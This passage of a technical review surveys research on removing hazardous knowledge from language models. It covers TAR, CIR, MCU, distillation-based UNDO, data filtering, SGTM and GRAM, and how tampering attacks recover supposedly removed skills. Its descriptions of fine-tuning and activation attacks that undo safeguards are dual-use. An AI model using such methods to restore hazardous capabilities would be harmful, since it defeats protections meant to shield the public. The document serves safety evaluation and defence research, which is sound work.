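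Shone and Dunlap's experiments on K-FADE and CUT are stronger evidence of usable knowledge. They changed the unlearned models' activations, and the models then assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers than to the wrong ones. No separate classifier had to extract the answers, so the control-task objection doesn't apply. The models could use the information to rank four options, but the experiments don't show how well they could have used it to write an explanation.

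A readout that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that knowledge is gone. Dingeto shows this with a model he trained to evade his method. The model still scored 71% when the prompt contained a trigger, so it had the knowledge. Without the trigger, the readout did no better than on questions whose answers the model had never learned.

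## Removal made to resist retraining: TAR and distillation

RMU, NPO and gradient ascent train a model to fail at a targeted skill, but a little fine-tuning often restores it. Some newer methods are also designed to resist this fine-tuning. If one of them works, a relearning test will recover little, and the tester must still determine whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to recover.

### Training against a simulated attacker

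Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) for models with public weights in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but can't use a large share of the computing power that the original training took. An attacker with that much computing power could train a new model without safeguards.

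TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. It then repeats a cycle 750 times. The program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. It measures how well the copy now predicts hazardous text, calculates which changes to the weights would make it do worse, and applies those changes to the original model. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

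$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the attacks used in training. $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ is low when the attacked copy does badly on hazardous text. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text have hardly changed. The two $\lambda$s weight these two losses. Applying the copy's changes to the original is a shortcut that avoids tracing the effect of each weight through all 64 steps, which an exact calculation would require.

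The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's loss high, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then came down as usual. Training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens worked better. With enough training, the effect lasted for the whole simulated attack.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

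| WMDP accuracy in % | Original | RMU | RMU after attacks | TAR | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 points on average, far more than RMU did.

The figures after attacks are averages over all the attacks, which can overstate how well a safeguard holds up against an attacker who tries several and keeps the best result. For example, if 20 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, and the other six brought it back to 69%, the average would be about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against unusual learning rates and against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

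### Five random seeds

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the public biosecurity version of TAR. They used the original code but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached a score of about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best score was above 60%, close to the score before TAR. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so the original tests were accurate but there were too few of them.

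Small changes to the fine-tuning mattered too. Attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the one written for the original tests. Qi and colleagues also noticed very large gradients during the first few steps of the attacks that tended to fail. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. When they started the fine-tuning more gently, the attack worked far more reliably. It largely restored the score even when they trained only on the general biology in the retain set.

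TAR therefore seems to have masked much of this knowledge. The failed attacks on TAR damaged the model, so their failure reveals little about whether the model still had the knowledge beforehand.

An earlier public version of TAR had a simpler weakness. Its biosecurity score rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its written replies. TAR's developers had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to protect the model's other abilities, and the version they trained without that text did not show this rise. But this version often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

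The TAR model had also lost much of its ability in other areas. Its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It complied with 32.2% of requests on one test of harmful requests, up from 22.2%, so TAR had weakened its earlier safety training. The 10.6-point drop on MMLU was a poor indicator of this damage because answering multiple-choice questions doesn't require a model to write coherent text.

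### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

A fairer comparison of TAR with other methods needs the same model and the same attacks. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of each at different stages of training, which made 65 models with the addition of a public TAR model. They tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of model tampering (changes to a model's activations or weights). For some of the methods, the table shows the version with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. MT-Bench is the conversation test, scored out of 10.

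| Method | Biosecurity accuracy, % | Best prompt attack, % | Best tampering attack, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

TAR looks much stronger in Che and colleagues' tests than in Qi and colleagues', probably mostly because the attacks were shorter. Che and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 16 steps on no more than 128 examples, while Qi and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps. Che and colleagues themselves gave little weight to TAR's resistance because the model struggled to write fluently.

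The short attacks are more informative about the other methods. For six of the eight, one fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. A single weight update can hardly have taught a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have been there already.

Tampering tests are also useful to a company that keeps its weights private and is concerned only about prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the models. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might recover, while prompt tests alone give only a minimum.

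### Forgetting Paris without forgetting Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, investigated why fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily. Unlearning can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways. It could remove the fact, but it could also disrupt how the model processes the word "capital" or make it less likely to give any answer after "is". They found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much.

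Sondej and Yang conclude that ordinary unlearning mostly damages representations that many facts share. Fine-tuning on an attacker's text repairs those representations because the text uses them too, and the unlearned facts return. This could explain why training on some of Deeb and Roger's facts brought back unrelated ones. In Sondej and Yang's experiments, unlearning usually survived fine-tuning if it happened before the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%. What the model unlearned after that point was usually easy to restore, and Deeb and Roger had allowed much more damage than that.

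Sondej and Yang had already worked on a method that tries to avoid the damage, MUDMAN, which Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. Like TAR, it fine-tunes a copy of the model to simulate an attacker. Before it changes the original model, it compares two gradients for each weight:

$$g = m\,g_u, \qquad m = 1 \text{ when } g_u\,g_r > 0, \text{ else } m = 0$$

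Here $g_u$ is the gradient for unlearning, $g_r$ is the gradient for keeping general ability, and $g$ is the gradient MUDMAN applies. The product $g_u\,g_r$ is positive only when both have the same sign. If unlearning would raise a weight but lowering it would help general ability, MUDMAN leaves that weight unchanged. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink until the unlearning nearly stops.

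Sondej and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a simulated attacker helps. Ordinary unlearning may deactivate the parts of a network that support a skill, and gradients can't change inactive parts further. Fine-tuning the copy would reactivate those parts, so the next round of unlearning could alter them.

The MUDMAN paper describes removing Python or hazardous biology from three small models, the largest with about a billion weights, and then retraining them on the removed subject. It reports that MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, but the comparison used an adapted TAR without its first stage. The biology test also left little room for a difference, because even a model with no unlearning scored only 43.5% after the same retraining. The paper acknowledges that these experiments can't settle whether MUDMAN removes a capability or only makes it harder to recover, and it recommends Deeb and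 Roger's test for that.

### Removing what facts have in common

CIR, the later method, was tested that way. It filters the activations and gradients from which training calculates each change to the weights. The program finds the average activation on the forget set, and then the directions along which activations vary most from one text to another. Sondej and Yang assume that these common patterns are irrelevant to any particular fact, so they take them out:

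$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{m})\,\mathbf{m}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{24} (\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is an activation, $\mathbf{m}$ is the average activation scaled to length 1, and the $\mathbf{p}_i$ are the 24 directions of greatest variation. The gradients are filtered in the same way, with 36 directions. What remains after filtering should mostly concern the fact to be removed from the model.

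For the test, they made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn facts behind WMDP questions, fine-tuned it on 80% of those facts, and measured its accuracy on the rest. They report that CIR lowered accuracy after fine-tuning 80 times as much as the best rival, Circuit Breakers, on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. Circuit Breakers trains a model's activations on hazardous text to point away from the original ones. The biology ratio is so large mainly because Circuit Breakers had almost no effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so Circuit Breakers must have lowered the biology score by at most about 1.25 points.

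Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR independently and report the actual scores. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, the loss Sondej and Yang designed for it, which pushes the outputs of a model's MLPs on hazardous text away from their original values. They also added their own method, MCU (Minor Component Unlearning). The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 65.1% on MMLU.

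| Accuracy in % | Cybersecurity after unlearning | After training on other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU, CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

CIR prevented most of the damage to general ability in both cases, but it made recovery much harder only when combined with MLP Breaking, so avoiding damage to shared representations is not enough by itself. With all three methods together, fine-tuning closed only a fifth of the gap between guessing and the original score. Some of that gain may not be knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions.

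Xiao and colleagues explain the results with a formula for how much of the unlearning a later attack reverses. They found that unlearning mostly shifts activations along the directions in which they vary most, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those shifts. Under simplifying assumptions, the share reversed along direction $k$ is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps, and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose $c = 0.01$. After 300 steps, an attacker has reversed 95% of the change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3% along one with variance 0.01. MCU therefore removes the high-variance directions from the unlearning loss, so that training has to make its changes along the others.

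By the same formula, the attacker would also reach 95% along the second direction after 30,000 steps, so MCU would only slow recovery. Xiao and colleagues also argue that an attacker's gradients along these directions tend to cancel out, so even unlimited training might not restore the directions, but they tested only limited retraining.

### Two students with the same teacher

Approximate unlearning usually aims for a model whose outputs match those of one that was never trained on the forget set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that fully met this aim would have lost the skill. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design, which they called the oracle, on only the English text.

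They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the once-bilingual student learned much faster than the oracle, while the other learned at about the oracle's speed. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the first model had learned all four operations and the oracle only addition and subtraction.

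The formerly bilingual student met the usual goal of unlearning about as well as any model could, yet it kept much of what makes Korean easy to learn. The experiment also provides a way to test for skills, which Deeb and Roger's method can't do. Like the anamnesis index, it uses a model with no head start as the comparison.

A developer who wants to remove a skill normally has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher and distilled it into a randomly initialised student. Because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, it can learn the teacher's behaviour without the hidden structure beneath it. The developer also doesn't have to sort the training text first. The student can be trained on Korean documents because it learns to match the teacher's predictions about them, which unlearning has made useless.

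They tried this with three unlearning methods. In every case the students relearned the removed skill more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The worst result came from arithmetic with RMU, where the teacher was poor. That teacher got 62% of additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplications and divisions. A better teacher, which had learned to spread its probability evenly on the unwanted problems, got 80% of the additions and subtractions right and solved 1.3% of the multiplications and divisions.

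### Adding noise to save computing

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and damage all of its weights.
3. Distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep.

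The second step uses the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its noise value is −0.20. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new weight is $0.4 \times 0.50 - 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.188$. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and that shrinking without any noise can also work. At $\alpha = 0$ the copy is unchanged, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 it is completely random.

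Greater damage slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. With Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, and even 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as resistant as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues counted compute in training steps, and a distillation step also involves running the teacher, so the real saving is probably smaller. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text, while filtering requires someone to label all of it, and this advantage may matter more in practice. A company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

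The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. With Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ and distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. UNDO slowed the return of both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show how well a full one would work.

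### Nothing left, or hard to reach

Qi and colleagues compare safeguards like TAR to a residential safe rated TL-15, a rating that certifies it will withstand an expert burglar with common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't depend on whether the safe contains anything. Similarly, a model may resist 500 steps of fine-tuning because the skill is gone, or because it is still there but hard to recover.

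Longer attacks are the simplest way to look for the difference. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) mostly studied defences that protect a model's refusals. After three passes through the harmful training data, the model was more harmful than at release in all 72 runs. The *TamperTest* framework records a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. If a model learns almost nothing for hundreds of steps and then suddenly answers questions on many topics, it has probably overcome a block. But any working model will eventually learn the removed subject if trained on it for long enough, so a late recovery needs something to compare it with.

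For facts, the tester can make the comparison with Deeb and Roger's held-out questions, as long as they also check whether the model learned the facts used for fine-tuning. A model that has learned those facts and still can't answer the held-out questions has probably lost the answers. If it can't learn even the fine-tuning facts, its failure on the held-out questions shows only that the fine-tuning didn't work. The tester could then try to teach it something harmless, such as the birth years of invented people. If that fails too, the model has become hard to train in general, which TAR's exploding gradients might cause under some settings.

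Some tests don't use fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap found evidence that answers form in the middle layers of a TAR model before later layers suppress them. This suggests that TAR masks the skill rather than erasing it, however long the model might resist retraining.

A skill's relearning speed is best compared with that of an oracle, a model that never learned the skill. Relearning at the same speed is good evidence that little is left, but a model that relearns more slowly is resisting retraining and might still have the skill. Lee and colleagues' fully distilled students came closest to the oracle's speed, and nothing in their training was designed to make an attack fail. Their partly damaged copies relearned faster than the oracle but slower than the suppressed model, so they had probably kept part of what supported the skill. Gemma-2-2B had no oracle for comparison, so the slower return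 of its hazardous knowledge doesn't show how much of that knowledge it still had.

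## Models that never learned the skill

The clearest test of erasure compares a model with an oracle, which never learned the skill and so has no hidden knowledge to recover. Lee and colleagues had an oracle to compare with their students because a model with 100 million weights is cheap to train twice. The tests of RMU and TAR on hazardous biology had no oracle, because training a second Zephyr-7B or Llama-3-8B on cleaned text would have cost far too much.

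In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used the same design and the same number of tokens for each, and filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for all but one.

### Filtering the training text

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and practice questions.

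The filter first searches each document for 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web pages, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then reads the flagged documents and decides which to keep. The classifier is needed because the term list also flags many harmless documents. In one labelled sample, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

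O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discards every flagged document without using the classifier. This removes 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the documents in the final stage. Their weak filter treats the web pages the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it discards only 5.0% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

| Accuracy in % | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
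|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| 405 questions that other models answered from the options alone | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Ranking answer texts, 1,076 questions | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Models that had read very little of this biology still answered about 40% of the standard WMDP questions correctly. The answer options contain many clues. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. The usual unlearning target of 25% is therefore probably below what a model that never learned the subject would score. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score to 26%. Although Llama is a different model from those that scored 40%, a score that low suggests that RMU also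 stopped it from using clues that a model without the knowledge could have used.

The fourth row gives scores from ranking the answer texts by probability, as Shone and Dunlap did, with a correction for length and no options in the prompt. The filtered models scored about 25%, so they were guessing. This partly answers the doubt that correct answers might rank first just because they read more naturally, since natural wording seems to help very little in biology after the correction for length.

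Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores either. O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 exam questions, after removing any with hazardous biology. Both gained about two points on the 868 harder questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

However, the unfiltered model didn't know much biology. It scored 36.3% on the answer texts, which means it knew about 15% of the answers after correcting for guesses. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it when it reached about 50% on the full test, to save compute for the filtered models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72.4% on the full test, and filtering might have to be more thorough to keep a model that capable equally ignorant.

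### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's 24,453 hazardous biology papers, which include the sources of the test questions. They trained for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, whereas Che and colleagues had stopped at 16 steps and Qi and colleagues at 1,000. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected one copy of the unfiltered model with Circuit Breakers and another with a version of Circuit Breakers that also trains against simulated attacks.

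The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than either protected model, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing defences. If the filtered models' scores rose somewhat, that would not be evidence of hidden knowledge, because the papers contain the answers and any working model will learn from them.

Fine-tuning on harmless text is more useful for detecting masked knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. This training therefore revived knowledge only in the model that had learned it.

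Even 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, because WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would take more expertise. They didn't test how much that would slow an attacker.

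### Higher scores without hidden knowledge

One attack tunes a fixed disturbance on 32 practice questions so that the model picks the right options when the disturbance is added to the activations in five layers. The attack was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the models had to rank answer texts without seeing the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance gave the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

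Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false details and invented terms, then mixed the results into a filtered model's training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. Instead, the false papers often raised the model's WMDP score, although they could hardly have taught it the right answers. Training on text that merely sounded like biology may have helped the model rule out implausible options.

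If a model that never learned the subject can gain points in these ways, a small rise in an unlearned model's multiple-choice score is weak evidence of masking. The large recoveries after RMU would be hard to explain in these ways alone. Ranking answer texts without showing the options is a safer test.

### Answers in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers and had a language model write a question about each that a non-expert should find hard without the abstract and easy with it. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

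Filtering had kept facts out of the models, but they could still understand a text that contained those facts. In Lewis's terms, part of what produces the correct answer is now outside the model, so its success with the abstract doesn't show that it already had the knowledge. This distinction is of little help to a developer whose model can search the web, because the model may find the missing facts there.

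Masking can make it harder for a model to use information supplied in its prompt, which erasure can't do. When O'Brien and colleagues added Circuit Breakers to the filtered models, the models resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract, because the method disrupts any processing of the subject. The combination still failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

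Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from other researchers, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. When the prompts included examples of harmful replies, an automatic grader scored the filtered model 0.85 out of 1 for harmful compliance and the unfiltered model 0.67. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from a few examples.

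### Removing words instead of documents

When a harmless article contains one hazardous paragraph, a document filter must either keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents, which suggests that short passages can teach a model something.

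Researchers tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations into features with readable descriptions, such as references to health, and labeled tokens as medical if they strongly activated several medical features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels to mark the rest of the training text.

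The marks on medical tokens were used in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but never trains the model to predict them. Token removal also takes them out of the input, replacing each one with a placeholder. Both methods damaged the model's biology skill less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical skill.

Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown:

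$$S = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(\ell)}$$

$C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $\ell$ is that model's loss on medical text. $C_{\text{unfiltered}}(\ell)$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

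The second figure is probably an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million weights, but their smallest model had 61 million. The figure is also based on how well a model predicts medical text, and a model that was never trained to produce medical words will do this badly. That makes their other tests important. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams and gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions, while their scores in other subjects hardly changed.

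They also compared filtering with RMU by fine-tuning each of the largest models on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. The token-removal model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times as many. Given the last result, it is not safe to assume that any filtered model is a good reference model, because the documents that pass a filter may still teach much of the subject.

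The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A linear probe separated medical from other tokens almost as well in the larger filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but probes had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. So a probe that detects a text's general subject doesn't show that the model knows anything about that subject. The ability to recognise medical text is also useful for refusal training. After training to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more other questions.

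Rathi and Radford don't assume that the slowdown will keep growing. A much larger model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, and they suggest testing models with more than 7 billion weights.

### Weights set aside for deletion

Developers can also let the model learn from passages that slip through, but confine what it learns to a part of the model they can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) call their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, they set aside a few weights in every layer. In their larger experiment, these belonged to 64 of a layer's 4,096 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens.

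Training then depends on how a text is labelled:

- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the weights set aside for it. The program calculates the gradient for the whole model and sets the rest of it to zero.
- Text labelled as harmless trains the rest of the model while the set-aside weights are temporarily zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual.

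After training, the developer permanently sets the set-aside weights to zero.

Hazardous text that the labels miss falls into the third group, so it could change any weight. Shilov and colleagues found that it still mostly changes the set-aside weights, apparently because those weights already process the subject and so receive the strongest gradients.

They measured what escapes by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

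$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1, because the model would learn from all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Spanish is an easy case, though, because many of its words never occur in English.

Their second experiment is more realistic. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

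| Method | Steps to regain biology | Biology tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

With the model that never saw the biology articles as the reference, the anamnesis index is about 0.15 for RMU and 1.08 for SGTM. RMU therefore left the model with a large head start, while this test detected none after SGTM.

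The small difference between SGTM and the weaker filter shouldn't count for much. SGTM had worsened the model's general performance about as much as cutting its training compute by 5% or 6% would, and a weaker model may learn everything more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a filtered model of equal general performance, the two eventually relearned biology at the same rate. They measured only how well the models predict text, because models this small score too poorly on WMDP for the results to be meaningful.

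### Four modules and sixteen models

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a company that wanted to offer virology to vaccine researchers and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presented a method that needs only one training run. AE Studio developed the method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), with Anthropic.

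GRAM adds neurons to every layer, grouped into modules, one for each category of dangerous knowledge. When the model trains on virology, it can use all its knowledge to predict the text, but only the virology module changes. The developer can later delete that module or keep it for approved users. The experiments used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-known programming language. Since each can be on or off, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ models.

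In tests on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The difference between models with and without the module grew with model size. In a separate test, a small amount of fine-tuning restored little more of the skill in a model with its module deleted than in a filtered model, while a conventional unlearning method was easy to reverse.

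The results are preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Like SGTM's evaluation, the tests measured text prediction rather than useful work. Some dangerous skills may also depend so heavily on general knowledge that no module could contain them. A programming module might hold the commands of one language, but much of the skill in finding security flaws is a general ability to read programs.

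The distinction between erasing and masking is fairly clear here for a user with no access to the deleted module. If a company publishes the weights without the virology module, the published model lacks whatever the module contained. If the company instead runs the full model with the module switched off, the knowledge is still in the model, but only the company can switch the module back on.

### Retraining as the meaning of unlearning

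Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should call a method machine unlearning only if it aims to match a model retrained without the forget set. They write the requirement as

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is a model retrained on everything except the forget set, and $\tau$ is the largest difference that counts as close enough. Training involves chance, so $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the whole range of models it might produce. The distance can compare either weights or behaviour.

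By this definition, much of what researchers call unlearning doesn't qualify. Yoon, Jun and No class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation. They think WMDP measures suppression because it checks only whether scores fall in certain subjects, not whether a method has deleted a defined set of training data. They object to the term "unlearning", which implies a stronger guarantee, and not to the methods themselves.

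Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses to answer those exact problems, it passes the usual tests, but the solutions may still have made it better at mathematics in general. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that advantage, so comparing the two models would reveal it.

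The choice of distance measure matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues' once-bilingual student matched its oracle's outputs almost perfectly but relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did. It would pass a test that compared only ordinary outputs and fail one that included fine-tuning. Yoon, Jun and No recommend running such recovery tests on both models. When retraining costs too much, they accept substitutes for the retrained model, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the forget set entered training.

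### When the retrained model is still dangerous

The standard works well for a person who wants their records removed from a system, but it is less suited to dangerous knowledge, because a retrained model may learn that knowledge from the remaining data.

Suppose 1,000 documents in the training data explain a dangerous technique, and the developer's forget set contains 950 of them. A large model retrained without the forget set could easily learn the technique from the other 50. A removal method that exactly reproduced this retrained model would meet the standard, but the resulting model could still explain the technique.

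Something similar happened on a small scale in the Wikipedia experiment. The model trained without the biology articles roughly meets the standard, but it still learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. An unfiltered model could have matched its predictions of biology text with about 5% of the full training compute. After SGTM, the figure was about 1%. If the forget set is the biology articles, SGTM removed more than the standard requires, which counts against it under that standard, although a developer worried about biology would prefer its result.

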